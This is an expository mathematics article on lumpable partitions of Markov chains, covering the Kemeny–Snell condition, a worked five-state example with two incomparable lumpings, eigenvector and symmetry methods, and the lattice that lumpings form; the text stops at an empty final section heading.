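# Non-uniqueness and observer-dependence of lumpable partitions of a Markov chain

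## Markov chains, partitions and the lumpability condition

A Markov chain is a model of a system that moves at random among a set of states. The probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state, a condition called the Markov property. Chains used in physics, biology and computer science are often too large to work with directly, so modellers may sort the states into groups and track only the current group. Merging states typically destroys the Markov property, as *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) notes. Groupings that preserve it are called lumpable partitions. Every chain with two or more states has more than one lumpable partition. These partitions can describe the same system very differently, and which one a modeller ends up with depends a good deal on what the modeller set out to observe.

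The Ehrenfest urn, an old toy model of a gas, shows why lumping a Markov chain is useful. N numbered balls lie in two urns, and at each step one ball, picked at random, moves to the other urn. A full description lists the urn of every ball, so 100 balls have 2^100 states, about 10^30. Recording only the number of balls in the first urn leaves 101 possible values. If the count is m, it falls by one at the next step with probability m/N, whichever m balls are in the urn. The count is therefore also a Markov chain. Chakraborty (2026), in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, treats the model at both levels and states the requirement for lumping in physical terms: all detailed states with the same count must have the same probability of moving to any given other count.

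### Chains, partitions and observables

A finite Markov chain has states numbered 1 to n. Its transition matrix P is n × n, and the entry p_ij is the probability that a system in state i will be in state j one step later. Each row sums to 1. If the row vector μ gives the probability of each state at the start (the starting distribution), then μP gives the probabilities after one step and μP^t gives them after t steps. A stationary distribution is a vector π of probabilities that a step leaves unchanged, so π = πP. Every finite chain has at least one, and it has exactly one if the system can get from every state to every other, perhaps in several steps. In that case, π also gives the long-run share of time that the system spends in each state.

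A partition divides the states into sets called blocks, with each state in exactly one block. For example, {1,2,3 | 4,5} is the partition of five states with blocks {1,2,3} and {4,5}. One partition is finer than another if each of its blocks lies inside a block of the other, and the other is then coarser. So {1,2 | 3 | 4,5} is finer than {1,2,3 | 4,5}, because it splits {1,2,3} in two. The finest partition is the singleton partition, which puts each state in its own block, and the coarsest is the one-block partition, which puts all the states together. Many pairs of partitions are not ordered this way, including any two different partitions with the same number of blocks, because splitting a block always increases the number of blocks.

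An observable is a function of the state that an observer can read or cares about, such as a count of balls, a temperature, or whether a lamp is on. Grouping the states that give the same reading produces a partition. The labels on the readings don't matter, so a lamp that shows red or green and a dial that shows 0 or 1 give the same partition if they change between the same states. Faccin, Schaub and Delvenne (2020), in *State Aggregations in Markov Chains and Block Models of Networks*, start from such a function and use it to define the classes. In practice, too, people usually choose what to measure first, and that choice determines the classes. Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2016), in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, point out that different macroscopic properties correspond to different partitions, so whether the observed process is Markov depends on the property as well as the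 system.

### The Kemeny–Snell condition

If an observer records only the current block at each step, the resulting sequence is called the block process. The standard test of whether it is a Markov chain comes from John Kemeny and J. Laurie Snell's textbook *Finite Markov Chains*, first published in 1960. Tian and Kannan (2006) restate the definition of lumpability and the theorem that gives this test in *Lumpability and Commutativity of Markov Processes*. A chain is lumpable with respect to a partition if the block process is a Markov chain for every starting distribution and its transition probabilities do not depend on the starting distribution.

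Let p(i, B) be the total probability of moving from state i into block B, that is, the sum of p_ij over all states j in B. By the theorem, the chain is lumpable with respect to the partition if and only if, for every pair of blocks A and B, p(i, B) is the same for every state i in A. This includes the case A = B, so all states in a block must have the same probability of staying in it.

Why is this enough? Suppose the record of blocks so far ends in A. The record generally does not reveal which state of A the system is in, but together with the starting distribution it gives each state i of A some probability w_i, and these weights sum to 1. Once the state is known, the earlier record has no further bearing on the next step, because the original chain is Markov. So the probability that the next block is B, given the whole record, is

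Σ w_i · p(i, B), summed over the states i in A.

This is a weighted average in which only the weights can depend on the past and the starting distribution. Under the condition, the numbers being averaged are all equal, so the average equals their common value, p(A, B), for every past and every starting distribution.

Conversely, if two states i and i′ in A have different probabilities of moving into B, then no single matrix of block probabilities works for every starting state. The record begins with A whether the chain starts in i or i′, but the probability that B comes next differs.

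The second clause of the definition, that the transition probabilities do not depend on the start, excludes some partitions that the first clause allows. Consider four states in which 1 always leads to 3, 2 always leads to 4, and 3 and 4 are absorbing. With blocks {1,2}, {3} and {4}, the block process is Markov from every start, because the system leaves the first block after one step and never returns. But the probability of going from {1,2} to {3} is the share of that block's initial weight on state 1, so it varies with the start and the partition fails the condition.

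*A Lumpability-Driven Taxonomy of Strong and Weak Stochastic Bisimilarities* (2026) uses "ordinary lumpability" for what much of the literature calls strong lumpability, and *Weak lumping of left-invariant random walks on left cosets of finite groups* (2024) gives "Dynkin's condition" as another name for the same property. More importantly, some statements of the theorem leave out the starting distribution. For example, Grimmett and Holmes (2025), in *Coalescence in Markov Chains*, ask only that the block process "forms a Markov chain". This is too loose unless it is required for every starting distribution, because a partition that fails the condition can still give a Markov block process for some starting distribution (weak lumpability). Exact lumpability is a different property that concerns the probabilities of transitions into states rather than out of them. Below, "lumpable" without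 an adjective means the Kemeny–Snell condition.

### The lumped chain

When the condition holds, the numbers p(A, B) form the smaller transition matrix of the lumped chain, with one row and one column per block. Grimmett and Holmes describe a step of a lumpable chain in two stages. From a state i in block A, the first stage selects the next block B with probability p(A, B), and the second selects a state j within B with probability p_ij / p(A, B). The second stage, which lumping discards, is the only one that depends on the exact state i within A. Its outcome does not affect which block comes after B, so an observer who watches only blocks can ignore it.

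The condition also has a matrix form, which is convenient for calculation. Let V be the matrix with a row for each state and a column for each block, whose entries are 1 if the state belongs to the block and 0 otherwise. The entries of PV are then p(i, B) for every state and block. Let U be the matrix that averages over the states of each block with equal weights. Tian and Kannan write the condition as VUPV = PV, which means that replacing each row of PV by the average row of its block changes nothing. The lumped matrix is P̃ = UPV, so the condition is equivalent to PV = VP̃, a form that Nilsson Jacobi and Görnerup (2007) also use in *A Dual Eigenvector Condition for Strong Lumpability of Markov Chains*.

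Two useful facts follow at once. Applying PV = VP̃ repeatedly gives P^tV = VP̃^t, so the small matrix forecasts blocks any number of steps ahead with no loss of accuracy. And if π is stationary for P, then adding up π within each block gives a stationary distribution for P̃. (Tian and Kannan prove the second fact for chains in continuous time. In discrete time it takes one line: πV = πPV = πVP̃.)

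### A chain with two lumpings

The reader can check all this by hand on the following small chain, made up for illustration. The rows of its transition matrix give the present state and the columns give the next state.

| From | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 | to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .30 | .30 | .10 | 0 | .30 |
| 2 | .15 | .15 | .40 | .30 | 0 |
| 3 | .05 | .05 | .60 | 0 | .30 |
| 4 | .10 | .10 | .10 | .40 | .30 |
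| 5 | 0 | 0 | .30 | .10 | .60 |

The system can get from any state to any other, so it has one stationary distribution. Solving π = πP gives (9, 9, 67, 16, 69)/170, or roughly (.053, .053, .394, .094, .406). The system spends about four fifths of its time in states 3 and 5.

The next table covers three ways of splitting the states into two blocks: {1,2,3 | 4,5}, {1,2,4 | 3,5} and {1,2 | 3,4,5}. For each state, it gives the probability of moving into the first block, which is the sum of the entries in that state's row for the states in the block. Checking the first block is enough because the probability of moving into the second is one minus this sum.

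| From | into {1,2,3} | into {1,2,4} | into {1,2} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .70 | .60 | .60 |
| 2 | .70 | .60 | .30 |
| 3 | .70 | .10 | .10 |
| 4 | .30 | .60 | .20 |
| 5 | .30 | .10 | 0 |

In the column for {1,2,3}, states 1, 2 and 3 all have .70, and states 4 and 5 both have .30, so the partition {1,2,3 | 4,5} is lumpable, with lumped matrix rows (.7, .3) and (.3, .7). In the column for {1,2,4}, states 1, 2 and 4 all have .60, and states 3 and 5 both have .10, so {1,2,4 | 3,5} is also lumpable, with rows (.6, .4) and (.1, .9).

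The agreement holds for the block totals, not the individual entries. For example, the system never moves directly from state 1 to state 4, or from state 2 to state 5. In the two-stage picture for {1,2,3 | 4,5}, the system moves from either state to {1,2,3} with probability .7. Given that it does, it lands in state 3 with probability 1/7 from state 1 and 4/7 from state 2. This difference has no effect on the sequence of blocks.

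The third partition is not lumpable. The probability of staying in {1,2} is .60 from state 1 but .30 from state 2, and the three states in the other block do not all have the same probability of moving to {1,2} either. Lumpability depends on where the system goes from the states in a block, so states 1 and 2 can fail the condition even though their columns are identical, meaning that the system is equally likely to move to either one from any given state.

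Lumpability fails here, and the probability of the next block depends on earlier blocks as well as the present one. Suppose the chain starts in its stationary distribution and the present block is {3,4,5}. The probability that the next block is {1,2} is .10 if the previous block was {1,2}, but about .063 if it was {3,4,5}. This is because a system that has just left {1,2} is more likely to be in state 4, the state most likely to return to {1,2} in one step. An observer who forecasts from the present block alone would therefore lose information contained in the earlier blocks.

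The two partitions that pass do not have this defect. One can be pictured as a red lamp that is on in states 1, 2 and 3 and off in 4 and 5, and the other as a blue lamp that is on in 1, 2 and 4 and off in 3 and 5. Someone who sees only the red lamp has a complete two-state model of it, in which the lamp is on half of the time and each spell of on or off lasts 3.3 steps on average. Someone who sees only the blue lamp also has a complete two-state model, but a different one, in which the lamp is on a fifth of the time, its on spells last 2.5 steps on average and its off spells last 10. Neither observer could forecast the next reading of their own lamp any better by learning the exact state of the system. Atay and colleagues call this property informational closure, and they regard a coarse description as a level of a system when it has this property, at least approximately. By that standard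 the five-state chain has two levels, and neither is above the other.

Neither partition is finer than the other. The second partition splits the block {1,2,3} by putting state 3 with 5, and the first splits {1,2,4} by putting state 4 with 5. Nilsson Jacobi and Görnerup point out that a chain can have several lumpings and that these are in general not related by successive refinement. The Kemeny–Snell condition tests each partition separately. Both partitions satisfy it, and it gives no basis for choosing between them. Counting blocks does not help, since each partition has two. The condition therefore does not settle whether the red lamp or the blue one shows the system's macroscopic state at a given moment.

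## Trivial lumpings and how many others a chain can have

Besides the red and blue partitions, the five-state chain has two lumpable partitions that need no calculation. The one-block partition is lumpable because every state moves into the single block with probability 1. The singleton partition, which gives each state its own block, is lumpable because no block contains two states whose probabilities of moving into a block could differ. Neither argument uses the entries of the matrix, so both partitions are lumpable for every chain. Grimmett and Holmes call these two partitions trivial, and they call a chain lumpable only if it has another lumpable partition.

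The singleton partition gives the original chain. The one-block partition gives a chain with a single state. It corresponds to an observable that has the same value in every state of the original chain, such as a lamp that is always on, so forecasts of that value are always right.

The coarsest lumpable partition of any chain is the one-block partition, since it is always lumpable and is coarser than every other partition. Asking for the coarsest lumpable partition as the simplest description that is still Markov therefore gives the same empty description for every system. If the one-block partition is excluded, the red and blue partitions tie for coarsest. The request needs a further condition, for instance that the partition must separate any states that a given observable distinguishes, and the answer then depends on the observable.

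### Typical chains have no others

For a partition of n states into k blocks, the Kemeny–Snell condition requires (n − k)(k − 1) equations to hold. Each state has k probabilities, one for moving into each block, and they sum to 1, so k − 1 of them are free. In a block of m states, m − 1 states must match the first in all k − 1 free probabilities, which gives (m − 1)(k − 1) equations. Adding these up over the blocks gives (n − k)(k − 1). This total is zero for the two trivial partitions, where k = 1 or k = n, and positive for all others.

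Lumpability over {1,2,3 | 4,5} imposes three independent equations on the transition matrix. A five-state transition matrix has 20 free entries, four in each row, so the matrices that are lumpable over this partition form a 17-dimensional slice of a 20-dimensional set. This slice has zero volume, as a plane does in ordinary space. Geiger (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Reduction of Markov Chains*, reports that the lumpable chains for a given coarse-graining function form a null set, and calls lumpability "quite rare". The trivial partitions are the exceptions. Since n states have finitely many partitions, and a finite union of zero-volume sets has zero volume, a typical chain has only the two trivial lumpings.

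Grimmett and Holmes give a short probabilistic argument for the same conclusion. They fill an n × n table with independent random numbers between 0 and 1 and divide each row by its sum to get a transition matrix. Any non-trivial partition has a block T that contains at least two states but not all of them. If the partition is lumpable, any two states in T must have the same probability of staying in T. These two probabilities come from different rows, so they are independent, and each has a continuous distribution, so they are equal with probability zero. Grimmett and Holmes state their lemma for a narrower notion, a kind of coupling between copies of the chain, but the lumpability condition is enough for the argument.

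"Typical" here means that the matrix entries have no particular relation to one another, and the chains that people write down are seldom like that. In the Ehrenfest urn, each ball has the same chance of being picked, which makes the count lumpable. Faccin and colleagues deliberately build lumpable chains from the equitable partitions of a network, in which any two nodes in the same block have the same number of links to each block. A walker who follows a random link therefore has the same probability of moving to a given block from either node. In estimated matrices, sampling error will almost always break such equalities, even if the real system satisfies them, which is one reason to study near-lumpable chains.

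### Chains in which every partition passes

Some chains are lumpable over every partition of their states. The number of partitions of n states is the Bell number B_n, which is 5 for three states, 52 for five, 115,975 for ten and more than 5 × 10^13 for twenty.

With three or more states, this happens exactly when the transition matrix has the form

P = λI + 1cᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, 1 is a column of ones, cᵀ is a row of non-negative numbers c_1, …, c_n, and λ is a number that may be negative. In terms of entries, p_ij = c_j whenever i and j differ, and p_jj = c_j + λ. The probability of jumping to state j is therefore the same from every other state.

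To prove one direction, suppose P has this form and i is in block A. Then p(i, B) is the sum of c_j over the states j in B, plus λ if B = A. This value is the same for every i in A, so the partition is lumpable.

Conversely, suppose every partition is lumpable. For each state j, take the partition with j in one block and all other states in a second block. Every state in the second block must have the same probability c_j of moving to j, which fixes all the off-diagonal entries. Since each row sums to 1, p_jj − c_j must equal 1 − (c_1 + … + c_n), which has the same value, λ, for every j. The proof uses only the n partitions that isolate a single state, so if these are lumpable, all the others are too.

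Three familiar chains have this form. The identity matrix, which describes a system that never moves, has λ = 1 and every c_j = 0. Independent draws, such as repeated rolls of a die, have λ = 0. A random walk on a complete graph, which always moves to one of the other n − 1 states with equal probability, has every c_j = 1/(n − 1) and λ = −1/(n − 1). If λ lies strictly between 0 and 1, the system stays put with probability λ and otherwise draws its next state from a fixed distribution that does not depend on its current state. *On equal-input and monotone Markov matrices* (2020) studies this family under the name "equal-input" matrices.

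Every partition of a die's faces satisfies the condition, including odd against even and {1,4 | 2,3,5,6}, because the present face carries no information about the next one that grouping could lose. Every partition also satisfies it when the transition matrix is the identity. The present state then determines the whole future, but the chain never leaves its current block, so grouping the states loses nothing that would help to forecast the block.

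### Finding lumpings from eigenvectors

Most chains of interest lie between these extremes. Checking one partition is quick, but a ten-state chain already has 115,975 of them, and checking them all soon becomes impractical as the number of states grows. Barr and Thomas looked for an alternative based on eigenvectors in *An Eigenvector Condition for Markov Chain Lumpability* (1977), because the existing conditions on P were hard to verify for large matrices.

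They used left eigenvectors, which are non-zero row vectors v with vP = λv. Let V again be the matrix that records which state belongs to which block, so that vV adds up the entries of v within each block. If the partition is lumpable, then PV = VP̃, and

(vV)P̃ = vPV = λ(vV).

So vV is either zero or an eigenvector of the lumped chain with the same eigenvalue. The lumped chain has only k eigenvalues, so if the n eigenvalues of P are all different, the other n − k left eigenvectors must sum to zero in every block. Lumping removes some eigenvalues and leaves the rest unchanged. D'Angeli and Donno (2013) note in *The Lumpability Property for a Family of Markov Chains on Poset Block Structures* that the gap between 1 and the remaining eigenvalues therefore never shrinks, which makes lumping a possible way to speed up convergence to the stationary distribution.

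The five-state chain has eigenvalues 1, .5, .4, .15 and 0. The table gives its left eigenvectors and its right eigenvectors, which are column vectors u with Pu = λu. The scale of each vector is arbitrary.

| Eigenvalue | Left eigenvector | Right eigenvector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (9, 9, 67, 16, 69) | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) |
| .5 | (2, 2, −4, 3, −3) | (4, 4, −1, 4, −1) |
| .4 | (1, 1, 3, −2, −3) | (1, 1, 1, −1, −1) |
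| .15 | (1, 1, −2, −2, 2) | (368, −227, −57, −108, 62) |
| 0 | (0, 1, −1, −1, 1) | (1, −1, 0, 0, 0) |

For the red partition {1,2,3 | 4,5}, the entries of the left eigenvectors for .5, .15 and 0 sum to zero within each block. For .5, the sums are 2 + 2 − 4 = 0 and 3 − 3 = 0. The remaining eigenvalues, 1 and .4, are those of the red lamp's two-state chain. For the blue partition, 1 and .5 remain.

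This has two drawbacks as a search method. Pairs of entries that sum to zero are easy to find, but larger groups are not. Also, a single eigenvector that cancels may not be enough to show that a partition is lumpable. The last eigenvector in the table also cancels on {1 | 2,3 | 4,5}, which is not lumpable because state 2 moves to state 1 with probability .15 and state 3 does so with probability .05. A three-block partition of five states needs two eigenvectors that cancel, and here the one for eigenvalue .15 does not. According to Nilsson Jacobi and Görnerup, Barr and Thomas pointed out that their result suggests no obvious algorithm.

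Nilsson Jacobi and Görnerup used the right eigenvectors instead. Suppose P is diagonalizable, meaning it has n independent eigenvectors. Then a partition with k blocks is lumpable if and only if P has k independent right eigenvectors that are constant on every block. Lumpable partitions can therefore be found by looking for equal entries within eigenvectors, which are much easier to spot than zero sums.

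The reason is clearest in terms of forecasts. If f is a function of the state, the vector Pf gives the expected value of f one step later for each present state. D'Angeli and Donno define lumpability as the condition that Pf is constant on blocks whenever f is. This is equivalent to the Kemeny–Snell condition, because if f is 1 on block B and 0 elsewhere, the entries of Pf are the probabilities p(i, B), and every other block-constant function is a weighted sum of such functions.

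The block-constant functions form a space of dimension k. If k independent eigenvectors lie in this space, they span it, and P maps the space into itself because it only rescales each eigenvector. Conversely, if P maps the space into itself and is diagonalizable, the space has a basis of k eigenvectors. Nilsson Jacobi and Görnerup also assume that no eigenvalue is zero, which the five-state chain violates, but a footnote resolves this by averaging P with the identity matrix. The resulting chain has the same eigenvectors and lumpings, and its eigenvalues here are 1, .75, .7, .575 and .5.

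### The full list for the five-state chain

Because the five eigenvalues are all different, each eigenvector is unique apart from its scale. Every lumpable partition corresponds to a set of these eigenvectors that includes the constant one. There are 2^4 = 16 such sets, so the search covers 16 cases instead of all 52 partitions. For each set, states with equal entries in all the chosen eigenvectors form a block, and the resulting partition is a lumping if it has as many blocks as there are chosen eigenvectors.

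The eigenvector for .15 has five different entries, so any set that contains it separates all the states. Of the eight such sets, only the one with all five eigenvectors works, and it gives the singleton partition. The eight sets without the .15 eigenvector are in this table.

| Eigenvalues used | Blocks | Eigenvectors | Number of blocks | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1,2,3,4,5} | 1 | 1 | yes |
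| 1, .4 | {1,2,3 \| 4,5} | 2 | 2 | yes |
| 1, .5 | {1,2,4 \| 3,5} | 2 | 2 | yes |
| 1, 0 | {1 \| 2 \| 3,4,5} | 2 | 3 | no |
| 1, .4, .5 | {1,2 \| 3 \| 4 \| 5} | 3 | 4 | no |
| 1, .4, 0 | {1 \| 2 \| 3 \| 4,5} | 3 | 4 | no |
| 1, .5, 0 | {1 \| 2 \| 3,5 \| 4} | 3 | 4 | no |
| 1, .4, .5, 0 | {1 \| 2 \| 3 \| 4 \| 5} | 4 | 5 | no |

So exactly four of the 52 partitions are lumpable: the two trivial ones, the red one and the blue one. The partition in the fifth row, for someone who watches both lamps, is not lumpable.

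A chain whose eigenvalues are all different can have at most 2^(n−1) lumpings, by the same count of sets. This limit doesn't apply when eigenvalues repeat, because any linear combination of eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue is also an eigenvector, and different combinations can have different sets of equal entries. In the extreme case, where the chain is lumpable over every partition, all the eigenvalues apart from 1 equal λ.

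Nilsson Jacobi and Görnerup work through a less extreme case, an eight-state chain from an article on Monte Carlo methods in community ecology. Two of its eigenvalues occur twice. They list ten lumpings, out of the 4,140 partitions of eight states:

| Number of blocks | Lumpable partitions |
|---|---|
| 1 | {1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8} |
| 2 | {1,2,3,4 \| 5,6,7,8} |
| 3 | {1,2 \| 3,4 \| 5,6,7,8} and {1,2,3,4 \| 5,6 \| 7,8} |
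| 4 | {1,2 \| 3,4 \| 5,6 \| 7,8} |
| 5 | {1,2 \| 3 \| 4 \| 5,8 \| 6,7}, {1 \| 2 \| 3,4 \| 5,7 \| 6,8}, {1,3 \| 2,4 \| 5,6 \| 7 \| 8} and {1,4 \| 2,3 \| 5 \| 6 \| 7,8} |
| 8 | the singleton partition |

There are more lumpings than states, so they cannot each come from a separate eigenvector. The four-block partition, for instance, appears only when several eigenvectors are considered together. Two of the five-block partitions appear only after one adds or subtracts eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue. The five-block partitions also group the states differently, with state 5 paired with 8 in one, with 7 in another and with 6 in a third.

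### Lumpings that come from symmetry

Symmetry explains many of these lumpings without eigenvectors. A symmetry of a chain is a relabelling g of the states that leaves the transition probabilities unchanged, so that p(g(i), g(j)) = p(i, j) for all i and j. Any group of symmetries divides the states into blocks called orbits, with two states in the same orbit if some symmetry in the group carries one to the other. The orbits always form a lumpable partition. If a symmetry g in the group carries i to i′, it also permutes the states within each block B, so the total probability of moving into B is the same from i and i′.

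Atay and colleagues illustrate lumpability with Kemeny and Snell's weather model of the Land of Oz, which has rain, snow and fine days. Swapping rain and snow leaves the transition matrix unchanged, so the two form a lumpable block, "bad weather". After either rain or snow, the next day is fine with probability ¼.

The eight-state chain has eight symmetries, including the identity, and they combine in the same way as the symmetries of a square. One of them exchanges 1 with 2, 5 with 8 and 6 with 7, and its orbits are the blocks of the first five-block partition. Every lumping in the table except the one-block partition consists of the orbits of some of these symmetries.

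A larger symmetry group gives a coarser partition or the same one, and the lumpability condition doesn't determine how much of the symmetry to use. D'Angeli and Donno study a chain on the leaves of a regularly branching tree, where the probability of moving between two leaves depends only on how far up the tree their branches meet. They prove that every lumping of this chain comes from symmetries of the tree. One kind of lumping sorts the leaves by their distance from a chosen leaf. On a tree with eight leaves and two branches at each fork, this gives blocks of 1, 1, 2 and 4 leaves. Changing the chosen leaf gives four different partitions in total. All four are lumpable, and the tree's structure doesn't single out any leaf as the reference.

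A smaller example from the same paper has four states in two pairs, {a,b} and {c,d}. From any state, the system moves to each state of its own pair (itself included) with probability 5/12 and to each state of the other pair with probability 1/12. The obvious macrovariable is the current pair, which is lumpable and persists from one step to the next with probability 5/6. D'Angeli and Donno instead lump the chain over {a,c | b,d}. This partition is also lumpable, but the lumped chain is a series of fair coin tosses, so the persistence is lost.

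Symmetry does not account for every lumping. The five-state chain has no symmetry except the identity. Only states 3 and 5 have equal probabilities of staying put, so any other symmetry would have to swap them, but state 1 moves to them with different probabilities. The chain's red and blue partitions are lumpable because certain sums of transition probabilities happen to be equal.

### Collective and individual variables

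Lumpability does not require a macrovariable to be collective, though physicists usually expect one to be, like the magnetization of a magnet or the number of balls in an urn. Consider n identical spins, each up or down. At every step, each down spin turns up with probability α and each up spin turns down with probability β, independently of the others. The full chain has 2^n states.

The total number of spins pointing up is lumpable, because exchanging any two spins is a symmetry. The state of spin 1 is also lumpable, because its next value depends only on its present value. The same holds for any subset of the spins. D'Angeli and Donno prove a corresponding result for chains that pick one component at random at each step and move only that one, such as the Ehrenfest urn. With 100 balls, the location of ball 17 is a two-state Markov chain that switches with probability 1/100 per step. By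 the Kemeny–Snell condition, it is as good a description of the gas as the number of balls in one urn.

Mixtures of the two kinds are also lumpable. An observer can ignore some of the spins, sort the rest into groups in any way, and record the number pointing up in each group. There are B_(n+1) ways to do this, because the ignored spins act as one more group, which may be empty. Each way gives a different lumpable partition, so ten spins have at least 678,570 lumpings. If α = β there are more, because the parity of the number of up spins is then lumpable too. It changes exactly when an odd number of spins flip, and the probability of that is the same in every state. Like the total, the parity depends on every spin, but few people would call it the macroscopic state of a magnet.

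Independent spins are arguably too easy a case. Suppose instead that each spin's chance of flipping depends on how many spins are up, as in simple models of a magnet. Exchanging two spins is still a symmetry, so the number of up spins is still lumpable. A single spin generally isn't, because its next value now depends on the others. Here the condition does favour the collective variable over the individual one. But a lumpable partition can still follow one particular spin. The permutations that leave spin 1 alone are also symmetries, and their orbits form a lumpable partition that records the state of spin 1 and the number of up spins among the rest. The same construction works for any other spin.

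## How the lumpable partitions of a chain are ordered

The four lumpings of the five-state chain are partially ordered by refinement. The red and blue partitions both lie between the one-block partition and the singleton partition, but neither is finer than the other. The lumpable partitions of any finite chain form a lattice. The finest common coarsening of two lumpable partitions, which keeps only the information they share, is always lumpable, but their common refinement, which combines their information, may not be.

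In a lattice, any two elements have a least upper bound, called their join, and a greatest lower bound, called their meet. Coarser partitions are higher in the order here, so the join of two partitions is the finest partition that is coarser than or equal to both, and the meet is the coarsest partition that is finer than or equal to both. Not every ordered set has joins and meets. Sequeira, Hespanha and Aguiar (2023), in *An in-reachability based classification of invariant synchrony patterns*, draw a small one in which two elements have no least upper bound, because both lie below j and k, and neither j nor k is below the other.

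The set of all partitions of n states is a lattice. The meet of two partitions is their common refinement, whose blocks are the non-empty intersections of a block of one with a block of the other. Their join puts two states in the same block if a path connects them in which every two consecutive states share a block in at least one of the partitions. In the five-state chain, states 3 and 1 share a block in the red partition, 1 and 4 in the blue, and 4 and 5 in the red. State 2 is with state 1 in both, so the join of red and blue is the one-block partition.

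Usually only a small fraction of a chain's partitions are lumpable, and a join or common refinement of two lumpable partitions might not be lumpable.

### Lumpability as invariance

For a partition Q, let W(Q) be the space of functions of the state that are constant on each block of Q. These are the functions whose values an observer can work out from the current block alone. As in the eigenvector method, Q is lumpable exactly when P maps W(Q) into itself, which makes W(Q) an invariant subspace of P.

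*Computation of balanced equivalence relations and their lattice* (Kamei and Cock, 2012) proves the same equivalence for matrices that describe networks, with sums of entries in place of the probabilities p(i, B).

W(Q) has one dimension for each block, so a coarser partition has a smaller space, and passing from partitions to spaces reverses the order. Kamei and Ruan (2020), in *Reduced Lattices of Synchrony Subspaces and their Indices*, describe the resulting lattice as the intersection of two lattices, one of all partitions and one of all invariant subspaces of the matrix. In the five-state chain the eigenvalues are all different, so P has 2^5 = 32 invariant subspaces, one for each set of eigenvectors. The 52 partitions give 52 spaces of functions, of which only four are invariant under P.

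### Why joins stay lumpable

Suppose Q and S are both lumpable. A function that is constant on the blocks of Q and on the blocks of S keeps its value along every path that defines the join, so it is constant on the blocks of the join. The converse holds because every block of Q or S lies inside a block of the join. The space for the join is therefore the intersection of W(Q) and W(S). If f lies in this intersection, then Pf lies in W(Q) because Q is lumpable and in W(S) because S is lumpable. P therefore maps the intersection into itself, so the join is lumpable.

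This also follows from the transition probabilities. Let C be a block of the join. C is a union of blocks of Q, so any two states in the same block of Q have the same probability of moving into C. C is also a union of blocks of S, so the same holds for any two states in the same block of S. All states on a connecting path therefore have the same probability of moving into C.

For example, in the eight-state chain from the previous section, the join of {1,2 | 3 | 4 | 5,8 | 6,7} and {1 | 2 | 3,4 | 5,7 | 6,8} is {1,2 | 3,4 | 5,6,7,8}, which is also in the table of the chain's lumpings.

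### Why common refinements can fail

The sum W(Q) + W(S) contains every function that is a function of Q's block plus a function of S's block. It is also invariant, because P(f + g) = Pf + Pg, but it is usually smaller than the space of functions on the common refinement. For instance, an observer of both lamps can tell whether both are on, which can't be written as a function of the red lamp plus a function of the blue lamp.

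In the five-state chain, the spaces for red and blue each have dimension 2 and share only the constant functions, so their sum has dimension 3. Their common refinement, {1,2 | 3 | 4 | 5}, has four blocks, so its space has dimension 4. Because of this extra dimension, the refinement may not be lumpable even though red and blue are. The table below gives the probabilities of the lamps' next readings from states 1 and 2, in which both lamps are on.

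| From | both on | red only | blue only | both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .60 | .10 | 0 | .30 |
| 2 | .30 | .40 | .30 | 0 |

From either state, the red lamp is on at the next step with probability .7 and the blue lamp with probability .6, as the lumpability of each partition requires. But the probability that the lamps are both on or both off at the next step is .9 from state 1 and only .3 from state 2. The probability of moving into {1,2} is .6 from state 1 and .3 from state 2, so the common refinement is not lumpable.

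Two lumpable partitions fix the probabilities for each observable separately, but lumping by their common refinement requires the joint probabilities. The separate probabilities are enough when the next readings of the two observables are independent given the present state, because the joint probabilities are then products of the separate ones. An observer of independent spins can therefore record any subset of them.

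Deterministic chains are another such case. If every state leads to exactly one next state, the present block of Q determines the next one, and likewise for S, so the pair of blocks determines the next pair. Aguiar (2018), in *Networks with asymmetric inputs*, reports a similar exception for networks whose cells each receive exactly one input of each type, but states it for sums of spaces. The exception holds for common refinements but seems too strong for sums. If four states all lead to state 1, every partition is lumpable, yet adding the spaces for {1,2 | 3,4} and {1,3 | 2,4} gives a three-dimensional space that is not the space of any partition.

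Sometimes the way the blocks overlap is enough to show that the common refinement is lumpable, without any probabilities. To check, we can draw a dot for each block of Q and each block of S, and a line between two dots whenever the blocks share a state. The lines correspond to the blocks of the common refinement, and the connected pieces of the drawing correspond to the blocks of the join. The dimension of W(Q) + W(S) is the number of dots minus the number of pieces. This equals the number of lines exactly when the drawing has no closed loop, and then the common refinement must be lumpable. In the eight-state chain, {1,2 | 3,4 | 5,6,7,8} and {1,2,3,4 | 5,6 | 7,8} give six dots, four lines and no loop, and their common refinement is the four-block lumping in the table. Red and blue give four dots and four lines that form a loop, and with a loop the common refinement may or may not be lumpable,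 depending on the probabilities.

### The diamond

When the common refinement of Q and S is not lumpable, there is still a coarsest lumpable partition finer than both. It is the join of all lumpable partitions finer than Q and S, of which there is at least one, the singleton partition. This join is lumpable, and it is still finer than Q and S because joining sets that lie inside a block of either partition gives a set inside the same block. It is the coarsest such partition because it is coarser than every partition in the join. Sequeira and colleagues use this argument to show that any collection of partitions is a lattice if it contains the singleton partition and the join of any two of its members. The collection keeps the ordinary join, but its meet may differ from the common refinement. The meet of two partitions is the coarsest member of the collection that refines their common refinement,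 and a refinement algorithm can compute it.

The only lumpable partition finer than both red and blue is the singleton partition. The lattice therefore forms a diamond, with the one-block partition at the top, red and blue side by side in the middle, and the singleton partition at the bottom. Lines connect red and blue to the top and bottom, but not to each other. In the lattice of all 52 partitions, {1,2 | 3 | 4 | 5} lies between the bottom and the middle row, but it is absent here because it is not lumpable.

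So two observers who each have a complete two-state description need all five states once they pool their readings. Together they can distinguish four situations, but when both lamps are on, the forecast for the two lamps depends on whether the state is 1 or 2, which neither lamp shows. Four states can be enough if the description doesn't have to work for every starting distribution. The columns for states 1 and 2 are identical, so the two states are equally likely after any step, and if they are also equally likely at the start, the pooled readings form a Markov chain. Even then, learning the exact state would improve the forecast for the two lamps, so the pooled description isn't closed in the way that each lamp's own description is.

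The same thing happens in the eight-state chain as in the five-state chain. The common refinement of {1,2 | 3,4 | 5,6 | 7,8} and {1,2 | 3 | 4 | 5,8 | 6,7} is {1,2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8}, which is not among the ten lumpings, so the meet is again the singleton partition.

### Coarsening may leave a choice

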